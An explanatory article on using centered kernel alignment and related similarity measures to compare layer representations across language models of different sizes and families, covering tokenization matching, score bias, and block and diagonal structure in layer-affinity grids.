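# Comparing large language models of different families and sizes with centered kernel alignment

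## What does CKA measure, and how is it used to compare two language models?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how similarly two neural networks arrange the same set of inputs. A high score means that inputs that are close together or far apart in one network tend to be so in the other. In its simplest form, CKA equals the RV coefficient, a statistic from the 1970s. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it to the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, working mostly with image classifiers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) applied CKA layer by layer to Pythia, a family of language models that share a design and differ in size.

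Much of the interest in such comparisons comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. On this view, the convergence strengthens as models become larger and more capable and are trained on more data and tasks.

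### From text to a representation matrix

The models compared here are decoder-only language models, which predict what comes next in a text. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 models and an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

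A layer's activation is the vector it outputs. The length of that vector, called the model's width, is the same for every layer in a model but varies between models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, while the 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

To compare two models, a researcher runs the same prompts through both and records one activation vector per prompt at each layer. Researchers can choose which token's vector to record. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) use the last token, the only position whose vector can depend on the whole prompt. Stacking a layer's vectors gives a representation matrix with one row per prompt and one column per dimension. Wolfram and Schein's main sample has 2,048 web texts, so the matrix for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter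 Llama model has 2,048 rows and 4,096 columns.

Two such tables from different models have matching rows because the prompts are the same, but their columns do not match. The widths may differ, and even at equal width, column 17 of one model need not correspond to column 17 of the other. Training starts from random weights, and a network can reorder its coordinates or flip their signs without changing its output, as long as the weights that follow change to compensate. Kornblith and colleagues note more generally that when a layer feeds into a fully connected one, multiplying its activations by any invertible matrix can be cancelled by multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse. Subtracting one model's vector from the other's would therefore mostly measure arbitrary differences in their coordinates.

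*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes the same difficulty in neuroscience, where researchers must decide which unit of a computational model corresponds to which recording channel in a brain. For both brains and language models, we can avoid matching the columns by comparing relations among the rows instead. For example, we can check within each model whether prompt 3 is closer to prompt 8 than to prompt 20, then compare the results across models.

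### The definition

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the representation matrices of two layers for the same $n$ prompts. The first step is centring: subtract from every column its own mean, so that each column sums to zero. Linear CKA is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^{\top}X$ records how far one coordinate of $Y$ rises and falls with one coordinate of $X$ across the prompts (it is their covariance, up to a constant). The numerator squares these entries and adds them over all pairs of coordinates, which is why nobody has to know which coordinate goes with which. The denominator divides out the overall size of each representation.

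An equivalent form makes the link to the rows plain. Write $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$. These are square grids of size $n$ by $n$, whatever the widths of the models, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product of prompts $i$ and $j$, a measure of their similarity within that layer. Kornblith and colleagues start from the identity

$$\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}=\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^{2}$$

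from which it follows that

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\;\lVert L\rVert_F}$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities, each flattened into one long vector. It reaches 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when no coordinate of one layer covaries with any coordinate of the other. The kernel is the function that computes the similarities, and the linear kernel is the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a kernel that decays with distance, got similar results in most experiments, and kept the linear version as their default. Most later work has done the same.

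Centring can greatly change the CKA score. For example, the columns (4, 4, 6, 6) and (4, 6, 4, 6) both have a mean of 5, and their deviations from it are uncorrelated, so their CKA is 0. Without centring, the same formula gives 0.92 because both columns consist of large positive numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four prompts: a statement and a question about cookery, and a statement and a question about law. Layer $X$ has a single coordinate, which separates the topics. Layer $Y$ has two, one that separates the topics and one that separates statements from questions. All the columns sum to zero, so they need no centering. The last two columns of the table show $Y$ after a rotation by 45 degrees.

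| Prompt | X | Y, first | Y, second | Rotated Y, first | Rotated Y, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery, statement | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Cookery, question | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Law, statement | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Law, question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

The two entries of $Y^{\top}X$, one for each column of $Y$, are 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the numerator is 4² + 0² = 16. In the denominator, $X^{\top}X$ is the single number 4. The matrix $Y^{\top}Y$ has 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √32, or about 5.66. The score is 16 / (4 × 5.66) = 0.71.

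The similarity tables give the same CKA. In $K$, an entry is 1 if the two prompts share a topic and −1 otherwise. In $L$, each prompt has similarity 2 with itself, −2 with the prompt that differs from it in both topic and form, and 0 with the other two. Multiplying the tables entry by entry and adding up the products gives 16 again. Dividing by the product of the tables' norms, 4 and 5.66, gives a CKA of about 0.71.

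After the rotation, neither coordinate of $Y$ stands for topic alone, and the entries of $Y^{\top}X$ become 2.83 and −2.83. Their squares still add up to 8 + 8 = 16. The columns of $Y$ still have squared length 4 and remain at right angles, so the denominator is also unchanged and the score stays at 0.71. Any rotation $Q$ leaves the score unchanged because it leaves the table of similarities unchanged: $(YQ)(YQ)^{\top}=YQQ^{\top}Y^{\top}=YY^{\top}$.

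The CKA score is only 0.71 because half of the variation in $Y$ concerns a distinction that is absent from $X$. A linear regression would still predict $X$ from $Y$ without error, since $X$ is an exact copy of one column of $Y$.

### What leaves the score unaltered, and what does not

CKA stays the same if the coordinates are rotated, reflected or reordered, or if every activation in a layer is multiplied by the same factor. Adding the same vector to every row also has no effect, because centring removes it. However, the score can change if some directions are stretched more than others. In the example, doubling the second column of $Y$ lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.24, while halving it instead raises the score to 0.97. Directions with more variance have more influence on the score, which contributes to several of the disagreements between measures.

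CKA is sensitive to some invertible linear maps that don't affect canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds the weighted combinations of columns in two matrices that correlate most strongly, and an invertible linear map doesn't change those correlations. This invariance is arguably desirable because a network can absorb any such map into its next layer, but Kornblith and colleagues gave two arguments against it.

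One argument is a theorem that any index invariant to all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation whose width equals or exceeds the number of inputs. With 2,048 prompts and a width of 4,096, as in the Llama case above, such an index could not distinguish between any two full-rank layers. The other argument is that scale carries information. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components (the directions along which their activations vary most). A measure that ignores scale cannot tell a match in these directions from a match in directions where activations vary little.

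They also tested the arguments by training ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer convolutional design but different initial random weights. For each layer of one network, they used each index to find the most similar layer of another. A sound index should pick the layer in the same position. Linear CKA did so 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and 15.1 per cent for the best CCA variant. The advantage was much smaller on Transformers, the architecture today's language models use. Every index found the corresponding Transformer layers with non-trivial accuracy, and one form of CCA was among the slightly better performers. For language models, the case for CKA over the other indexes therefore rests more on the arguments than on this experiment.

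The ordinary CKA formula gives scores that are too high when the columns outnumber the rows, even for random matrices, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) show in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. A debiased version of CKA averages about zero for unrelated representations, so its scores can be negative.

### Two other measures: RSA and mutual k-NN

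*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), covers several dozen measures, including CKA. Two others appear repeatedly in work on language models.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is the method that Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed for brain data. List the distances between all pairs of prompts in one layer, list them in the same order for the other layer, and correlate the two lists:

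$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}(d_X,\,d_Y)$$

Here $d_X$ holds the $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise distances among the rows of $X$, and $d_Y$ those among the rows of $Y$. For 2,048 prompts, each list has about 2.1 million entries. The result depends on which distance and which type of correlation are used. Rotating the activations leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but generally changes distances based on the correlation between two activation vectors. In the four-prompt example, the Euclidean distance in $X$ is 0 between prompts on the same topic and 2 between prompts on different topics. In $Y$ it is 2 between prompts that differ in one respect and 2.83 between prompts that differ in both. The correlation between the two lists is 0.50, while the CKA for the same data is 0.71, so scores from different measures are not on the same scale.

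Mutual k-NN (for "nearest neighbours") drops most of the distances. For every prompt $i$, find the $k$ prompts whose activations lie closest to it in each layer, and count how many appear in both sets:

$$m_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,N_k^{X}(i)\cap N_k^{Y}(i)\,\right|$$

$N_k^{X}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of prompt $i$ in $X$. Wolfram and Schein illustrate the count with a web page about ice climbing. They found its ten nearest neighbours among the other 2,047 texts in the sample, once at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and once at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Seven texts were in both sets, so this page contributes 0.7 to the average. Some researchers divide by the size of the two sets combined instead of by $k$, which would give 7/13, or 0.54, here. A reader who compares numbers across papers therefore has to check which version each one uses.

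Wolfram and Schein use cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Rotation and uniform scaling therefore do not change the neighbours, just as they do not change CKA. Adding a constant vector to every row can change the neighbours, because this version of the measure does not centre the data.

Huh and colleagues show how mutual k-NN relates to CKA. CKA's numerator is a sum over all pairs of prompts. If we keep only the pairs that are near neighbours in both layers and count each one as 1, however similar the two prompts are, we get mutual k-NN, up to a constant factor. CKA and RSA are global measures because they depend on every pair of prompts, even unrelated ones. Mutual k-NN is local because it depends only on which prompts are near each other, and it ignores the order of the neighbours within each set.

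### Affinity matrices and relative depth

Each of the three measures compares one pair of layers. To compare whole models, researchers can use any one of these measures to score every layer of one model against every layer of the other, then arrange the scores in a grid called the affinity matrix. The smaller Llama 3 model above has 32 layers and the larger has 80, so their grid has 32 rows and 80 columns. Building it requires running the same prompts through both models, storing one representation matrix per layer, and computing 32 × 80 = 2,560 scores.

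Relative depth, a layer's position divided by the number of layers in its model, is a better guide to such a grid than layer number. Layer 32 is the last layer of the smaller model but only 40% of the way through the 80-layer larger one. Layer 8 of 32 and layer 20 of 80 both have relative depth 0.25. Each layer step in the smaller model corresponds to two and a half in the larger, so some layers have no exact counterpart. For example, layer 5 of the smaller model falls between layers 12 and 13 of the larger.

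A layer's relative depth also depends slightly on how layers are counted. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists 33 layers for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, while Meta lists 32, presumably because the paper also counts the token vectors that enter the first layer. The difference changes relative depth by at most 0.03, which is about one layer in a model of this size.

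If the two models pass through similar arrangements of the prompts in the same order and at a proportional pace, the high scores in the grid form a band from the corner where both models begin to the corner where both end. This pattern, called diagonal structure, requires the cells along the band to score higher than the cells away from it. If every cell read 0.9, the models would be alike by that measure, but the grid would not show which layers correspond. For that reason, Wolfram and Schein base their argument on the pattern of scores and do not claim that mutual k-NN is the correct measure of similarity.

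Kornblith and colleagues drew grids of this kind for image classifiers of different depths. They interpreted the grids as showing that a deeper network's extra layers in effect fit between those of a shallower one. Comparing layers by relative depth relies on this assumption.

The other common pattern is block structure, in which consecutive layers score high with one another and low with the layers outside the block. Kornblith and colleagues found an extreme case when they compared the layers of a single network, a small classifier whose layers they had repeated until it was eight times as deep. By CKA, more than half of the network was similar to its last layer. To check this, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. These classifiers' accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers in the block were adding little.

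## How are activations matched when models split text differently?

CKA needs row $i$ of both representation matrices to stand for the same thing, but two tokenizers can cut the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Suppose that tokenizers A and B cut "The lighthouse keepers retired." like this, with each token's position in brackets:

| Text | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| The | The (1) | The (1) |
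| lighthouse | lighthouse (2) | light (2), house (3) |
| keepers | keep (3), ers (4) | keepers (4) |
| retired | retired (5) | ret (5), ired (6) |
| . | . (6) | . (7) |

At each layer, a model with tokenizer A produces six vectors for this sentence and a model with tokenizer B produces seven. If every token had its own row, the third row would pair "keep" with "house", and B's seventh row would have no match. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives every token position in its evaluation texts a row, which works only if both models split the texts identically. For models with different tokenizers, researchers have to reduce the tokens to something both models share.

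### The last token

Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, point out that similarity measures assume that rows correspond exactly, which fails when models tokenize text differently. They avoid the problem by recording only the vector of each prompt's final token. Every model uses this vector to predict what comes next, so they argue that it has a similar meaning across models. They compared only last layers, where the model is about to turn the vector into a prediction. The argument is weaker at the middle layers, which Wolfram and Schein also compare, because the prediction is still many steps away.

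The drawback of using one position to represent a whole text is that its vector may reflect how the text ends more than what it is about. In Wolfram and Schein's ice-climbing example, many of the neighbours at layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. They found no such feature among the neighbours at layers 30 and 40. The agreement between the two models is real in both cases, but at the earlier layers it may reflect little more than the last few words of each text.

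The final tokens can also differ. Without its full stop, the sentence above would end in the token "retired" for one model and "ired" for the other. If a researcher truncates long texts at a fixed number of tokens, the two models' inputs end at different words. Truncating by characters before tokenizing avoids this.

### The mean over all tokens

Mean pooling, which averages the vectors of all the tokens, also gives one row per prompt. *DEPART* (2026) uses it to compute CKA between a model's representations of English sentences and their translations. The paper rejects an alternative measure that requires pairs of tokens, because these are ill-defined when the tokenizations differ. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) justifies pooling by citing earlier findings that pooled vectors from generative models capture meaning about as well as those from dedicated text-embedding models.

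Mean pooling uses the whole text but gives equal weight to vectors computed from very different amounts of context. For example, every sentence that begins with "The" has the same vector at that word.

The number of tokens matters too. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the effect for the cosine similarity between two pooled vectors, which is a different measure from CKA. They start from the observation that the token vectors in a layer tend to point in roughly the same direction. They write each vector as $h_i=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens, $\varepsilon_i$ is independent random variation with mean zero, and $\sigma$ sets its size. The mean over $n$ tokens is then

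$$\bar h=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,z$$

where $z$ has the same spread as a single $\varepsilon_i$. Averaging preserves the common part in full and shrinks the random part. For two unrelated texts of $m$ and $n$ tokens, in a layer of width $d$, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho/m}\,\sqrt{1+\rho/n}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

which rises with the length of either text. Mitra and Kumar checked this on random vectors, without any language model, using a width of 4,096, $\sigma=1$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert=10$, so that $\rho$ is about 41. With those values, the formula gives 0.71 for two unrelated texts of 100 tokens each, and 0.62 if one of them has only 50.

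The effect also appeared in real models. Mitra and Kumar ran four code models on 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. They used mean-pooled cosine similarity to compare the Python solutions with those in the other languages. The ratio of token counts alone explained 52 to 75 per cent of the variance in apparent similarity.

Centring removes $\mu$, so the common direction can't inflate the CKA score, but the random part of a pooled vector still shrinks as the text gets longer. Under Mitra and Kumar's assumptions, the pooled vector of a 25-token text lies about twice as far from $\mu$ as that of a 100-token text. After centring, its dot product with itself is about four times as large, so short texts weigh more in the score.

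The tokens of a real text also share something, such as a topic. Averaging their activations preserves this shared part but shrinks the variation between tokens. A tokenizer that splits the same text into more tokens can therefore change the balance between the two, which changes the CKA score. The size of this effect is hard to predict because the pieces of a single word are hardly independent samples. Mitra and Kumar's CKA results do not show how large it is, since they computed CKA on individual tokens rather than on means. It would help if studies that use mean pooling reported each tokenizer's fertility, which *DEPART* defines as the average number of tokens per word.

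### Matching positions within the text

A third approach keeps more than one row per text by finding places where the tokenizers agree. The strictest version keeps only the tokens that are identical in both tokenizers' output. In the lighthouse sentence, these are "The" and the full stop, so this version discards the three words that carry most of the meaning.

Mitra and Kumar do something similar to compare sentences with their translations in one model, keeping only sentence pairs with at least three tokens in common. They report an average CKA of 0.9997 between English and French in Mistral-7B, and take it as evidence of genuine convergence between the languages. They compute a separate CKA for each sentence pair, so a matrix may have as few as three rows and thousands of columns. The average is weak evidence of similarity, because random matrices of that shape also score close to 1 due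 to the upward bias that Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe describe.

A looser rule keeps every position where both tokenizers end a token on the same character. The example has five such positions, at the ends of the four words and at the full stop. In decoder-only models, the two vectors at such a position are computed from the same text. The tokens ending there may still differ, as when one tokenizer produces "lighthouse" and the other "house". The rule also drops any token that ends where the other tokenizer has no boundary.

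Aligning tokens by character spans avoids that loss. For each word, a researcher averages the vectors of the tokens within it, so the average of "light" and "house" is matched with "lighthouse". The example again gives five rows, but now every token contributes. Klabunde and colleagues note that aligning tokenizations allows finer comparisons but takes more computation. It also brings back some averaging, but over a few pieces of a word rather than a whole text.

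These choices can change the score a great deal. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with models that each learned a single language. The models share an architecture but have separate vocabularies and training texts. Zhou and colleagues gave them translations of the same sentences and computed CKA at the last layer in three ways. The table gives averages over 36 language pairs and four collections of sentences, with a control in which they shuffled the sentences of one language.

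| What a row represents | Matching sentences | Shuffled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence, plain mean | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| A sentence, mean with more weight on later tokens | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| A word, mean of its tokens | 0.36 | 0.03 |

Comparing activations by word instead of by sentence halves the score, although the models and sentences are the same. Some of the fall may come from the software that paired words with their translations, since any mistake puts unrelated words in the same row. Comparing two models in the same language would not need that step. Matching by word is also a harder test, because two models can have similar patterns of similarity between sentences but different ones between the words within them. The same pair of models may have a CKA of 0.4 between words and 0.7 between sentences.

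### Which choice works better?

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described in 1,024 captions. They then used debiased CKA to compare its last-layer vectors with an image model's vectors for the corresponding pictures. Averaging over the 128 tokens that Qwen generated gave a score of 0.410, higher than any single token. Averaging over the prompt tokens gave 0.184, about the same as the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt.

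The final position did much better than averaging over positions in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026). The paper grouped Reddit comments by their Llama-3.2-1B vectors and measured how well the groups matched 28 emotion labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The final position scored 0.171, the mean over the comment 0.045, and the mean over the whole prompt 0.042. This was an exploratory test on one small model, and the prompt asked the model to name the emotion, so the final position came just before its answer.

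The results are compatible if information builds up towards the end of a prompt but is spread across a generated answer. Neither result is a reason to prefer the mean when comparing models on fixed prompts. However, both come from testing pooling methods against an outside standard (pictures or emotion labels), and a method that captures meaning better does not necessarily measure the similarity between two language models more accurately.

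### A score of zero at the embedding layer

The choice of token can also produce a misleading result. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compare instruction-tuned models on 800 reasoning problems. They report a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers but 0.000 at the embedding layer, where a model looks up a fixed vector for each token regardless of context. They attribute the zero to the models' different vocabularies and conclude that the similarity arises through learned transformations in later layers.

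Different vocabularies are an unlikely cause, because the CKA formula doesn't use a token's position in the vocabulary. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) computes CKA between the input embeddings of 17 models from seven families, using 7,460 first names that are single tokens in all of them. The average is 0.694 within families and 0.544 between them. Some of the similarity between families may be upward bias, but the average is far from zero. Zhou and colleagues included the embedding layer when they compared models with separate vocabularies, and matching sentences scored above shuffled ones at every layer.

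Even unrelated embeddings should not score 0.000 here. Usama and Chang use the ordinary CKA formula, which would give about 0.72 for two matrices of random numbers with 800 rows and 2,048 columns. Having only a few distinct final tokens would not produce a zero either. If half the prompts ended in a full stop and half in a question mark, each model's embedding matrix would contain just two distinct rows, repeated in the same pattern, and CKA would be exactly 1 regardless of the models' vocabularies.

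If every prompt ended in the same token, the CKA score for the embeddings might appear as zero. This could happen with instruction-tuned models, which usually receive their prompts inside a chat template, a fixed frame that marks where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. Iyer and colleagues warn that the template may place special tokens at the final position. A prompt format that always ends in "Answer:" would have the same effect. All 800 rows of the embedding matrix would then be identical, and subtracting the column means would leave only zeros. The numerator and denominator of CKA would both be zero, making the score undefined, but a program that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero would report 0.000.

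Usama and Chang take their vectors from the last input position, but they do not state whether they applied a template or which tokens their prompts end in. The shared-token explanation is therefore unconfirmed, though it fits the zero much better than their explanation does. Counting the distinct final tokens in each model's inputs would show whether it is right. Until then, the zero is poor evidence that the models start out dissimilar. Later layers would not have this problem, because there the vector at the final position also depends on the rest of the prompt.

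None of these studies changes only the tokenizer while keeping the model design and training data fixed. Zhou and colleagues come closest, but their models differ in language and training text as well as vocabulary. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* reports higher scores within families, but models in a family tend to share much more than a tokenizer. A direct test would train one architecture on the same text with two tokenizers, then compare the CKA between those models with the CKA between two models that share a tokenizer and differ only in their random starting weights.

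## Do layers at the same relative depth match across sizes and families?

Models of different sizes are easiest to compare within one family, because they usually share a tokenizer. All the Pythia models do, so Brown and colleagues could give every token its own row. They ran the models on 1,000 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, Pythia's training data, then computed CKA between layers for each passage and averaged the scores. They used debiased CKA, so the upward bias of the ordinary formula does not explain their high scores.

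### Sizes within one family

Comparing the 32 layers of Pythia-6.9B, the largest model in the study, with one another reveals block structure. The first three layers form one group, the next 28 form another, and the final layer stands alone. Scores are high within each group and low between groups. They also fall gradually as two layers get further apart, although the paper states the reverse, apparently by mistake.

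Blocks also appear between models. The early layers of Pythia-1B, 1.4B and 2.8B are all highly similar to those of Pythia-6.9B. Brown and colleagues suggest that early layers share the task of turning the tokenizer's sometimes unnatural pieces into more useful units, such as compound words. The choice of rows may also contribute, because early in a network a token's vector still depends largely on the token itself, and every Pythia model receives the same tokens.

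The middle layers of Pythia-1B and 1.4B also resemble those of Pythia-6.9B, but the match is between broad stages. By relative depth, layer 8 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B should correspond to layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. If layer 8 has high CKA scores with most of Pythia-6.9B's 28 middle layers, there is little reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 12 or layer 20.

The end of the early block is easier to locate, and its relative depth varies across the Pythia models. The block is three layers long in Pythia-1B, 1.4B and 6.9B, which have 16, 24 and 32 layers, so it ends at relative depths of 0.19, 0.13 and 0.09 respectively. Near the start of the network, a layer's number seems to be a better guide than its relative depth to which layers match.

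Pythia-2.8B is an exception. Its middle layers have low CKA with those of every other Pythia model in the study with at least 1 billion parameters, and its early block is two layers long instead of three. Depth cannot be the reason, since Pythia-6.9B also has 32 layers. Brown and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that the cause is the size of its attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. Each head in Pythia-2.8B has 80 dimensions, compared with 256 in Pythia-1B and 128 in the 1.4B and 6.9B models. The three smallest Pythia models have heads of only 64 dimensions, so comparing their middle layers with those of the larger models would be a simple way to test this.

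Whatever the cause, the exception shows that models can improve steadily with size without their middle layers becoming steadily more similar by CKA. Larger Pythia models generally do better on benchmarks and predict text more accurately, and the 2.8B model had not stood out from that trend.

CKA can show a diagonal between models of the same family. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025), a paper on transferring knowledge between models of different sizes, applies CKA to two Llama 2 chat models running on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It reports high similarity between the two models' layers in general and the highest along the main diagonal, almost layer by layer from shallow to deep. This diagonal is clearer than the one in the Pythia study, but the models, the texts and the way of computing CKA all differ, so we cannot tell which of them accounts for it.

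### Blocks within newer models

Models other than Pythia also have blocks of similar layers. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) compares the layers within several language models and finds a block of similar middle layers, while the first two layers and the last are less similar to the rest. Usama and Jung (2026) provide the most extensive evidence in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*. They computed the full CKA grid for thirteen models from six families, with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters, using 512 web texts of 128 tokens and averaging each text's vectors into one row. For the models whose grids they show, they describe an early group of layers, a large middle group and a late group.

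Their main finding is that, among layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8, non-adjacent pairs outnumber adjacent ones by between 3.6 and 15.9 to 1. These ratios are high partly because a deep model has far more non-adjacent pairs than adjacent ones. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, which make 25 adjacent pairs and 300 others, so its ratio would be 12 to 1 if every pair passed the threshold. The share of non-adjacent pairs that pass is more informative, and the table gives it for seven of the models, calculated from the published counts.

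| Model | Layers | Adjacent pairs at 0.8 or more | Non-adjacent pairs at 0.8 or more | Share of non-adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 of 31 | 182 of 465 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 | 19% |
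| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46 of 47 | 200 of 1,081 | 19% |

In Gemma-2-2B, every pair of layers has a CKA of at least 0.8, including the first and last. The whole model is therefore a single block at this threshold, though higher thresholds may reveal finer groups. Layers in the Qwen models differ much more from one another. Because Gemma-2-2B's layers are so similar by this measure, a CKA grid comparing it with another model would probably show little trace of a diagonal.

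The threshold is also easier to reach than it looks, because Usama and Jung use the ordinary CKA formula. That formula would give about 0.82 for two random matrices with 512 rows and 2,304 columns, the width of Gemma-2-2B's activations. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which reduces this upward bias, and the many Qwen pairs below 0.8 show that it can be much smaller in practice. But it may still inflate some of the high scores.

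In Qwen2.5-7B, Usama and Jung found that the first three layers and the late layers belong to the same group, though they give the late layers as 19 to 27 in one passage and 25 to 27 in another. *Sliding-Window Merging* reports that the first and last layers each differ from the middle, but they can still resemble each other. In Pythia-6.9B, however, scores between the early layers and the final layer are low. If early layers do resemble late ones, a comparison between two models can show high scores in the corners of the grid furthest from the diagonal.

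In the very deep image classifier that Kornblith and colleagues studied, the layers in the block added little to the result. In language models, however, layers with a CKA above 0.8 are far from interchangeable. Usama and Jung tried to use the blocks in these models to make them smaller. They sorted each model's layers into groups by similarity, kept one layer per group, and briefly retrained what was left. For Gemma-2-2B, they used CKA to form the groups and removed half the layers. Even after retraining, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 54.6, up from 10.1.

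### Twenty-four models from five developers

Wolfram and Schein compared 24 open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Of the 276 pairs, 216 join models from different developers. One model, Falcon Mamba, has no attention heads. Several others are instruction-tuned versions of models in the same list, so the pairs are not independent pieces of evidence.

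Each pair's affinity matrix contains mutual k-NN scores at k = 10, computed from last-token activations on 2,048 web texts. For the ice-climbing page, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B share seven of ten neighbours, and layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma share six. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama share none. On this page, then, Llama's layer 10 matches Gemma's layer 20 much more closely than it matches Llama's own layer 30.

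The neighbours change completely between two layers of one model, and they change in a similar way in the other model. This is more informative than agreement alone, because two models that had the same neighbours at every layer might only be picking up obvious similarities between the texts that any network would detect.

The example fits relative depth only loosely. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40 are at almost the same relative depth, 0.94 and 0.95. But Llama's layer 10 is at 0.31 and Gemma's layer 20 is at 0.48. Matching by relative depth would pair Llama's layer 10 with Gemma's layer 13.

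The full grids show the same pattern on average, which one text alone could not establish. Diagonal structure appears across the range of models. Changing k raises or lowers the scores but doesn't remove the diagonal, even at k = 1, where a text counts only if both layers agree on its nearest neighbour. For each layer of one model, Wolfram and Schein also found the most similar layer of the other. In all their pairs, this best match is at nearly the same relative depth. The best matches are about as similar for middle layers as for early and late ones. In the Pythia study, by contrast, the early layers were the most consistently similar.

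### Testing the diagonal

To test for a diagonal, we first have to say which cells belong to it. In a square grid, these are the cells where the two layer numbers are equal. Most of the grids are not square, because the models differ in depth. Wolfram and Schein therefore define a generalized diagonal. If the deeper model has $n$ layers and the shallower one $m$, the cell for layer $i$ of the deeper model and layer $j$ of the shallower one belongs to the generalized diagonal when

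$$j\le i\le j+(n-m)$$

For Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, $n-m$ is 10. Llama's layer 10 is therefore paired with Gemma's layers 10 to 20, which puts the example above at the edge of the band. The test is whether the mean score inside the band is higher than the mean score outside it, and it was for every pair of models.

A one-sided t-test, the standard way to compare two means, gives a p-value of at most $8\times10^{-7}$ for every pair. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. The largest p-value is the relevant one because the claim is that every pair has a diagonal. Using it also means that testing 276 pairs does not make a false positive more likely.

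However, the t-test assumes that the cells are independent, and they are not. The grid for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B has 1,344 cells, all computed from only 74 representation matrices, one for each layer of the two models. Cells in the same row share one layer's activations. Neighbouring rows are also similar, because each Transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives. High scores therefore come in patches. If a patch fell on the diagonal, the t-test would count its 25 or so cells as independent confirmations.

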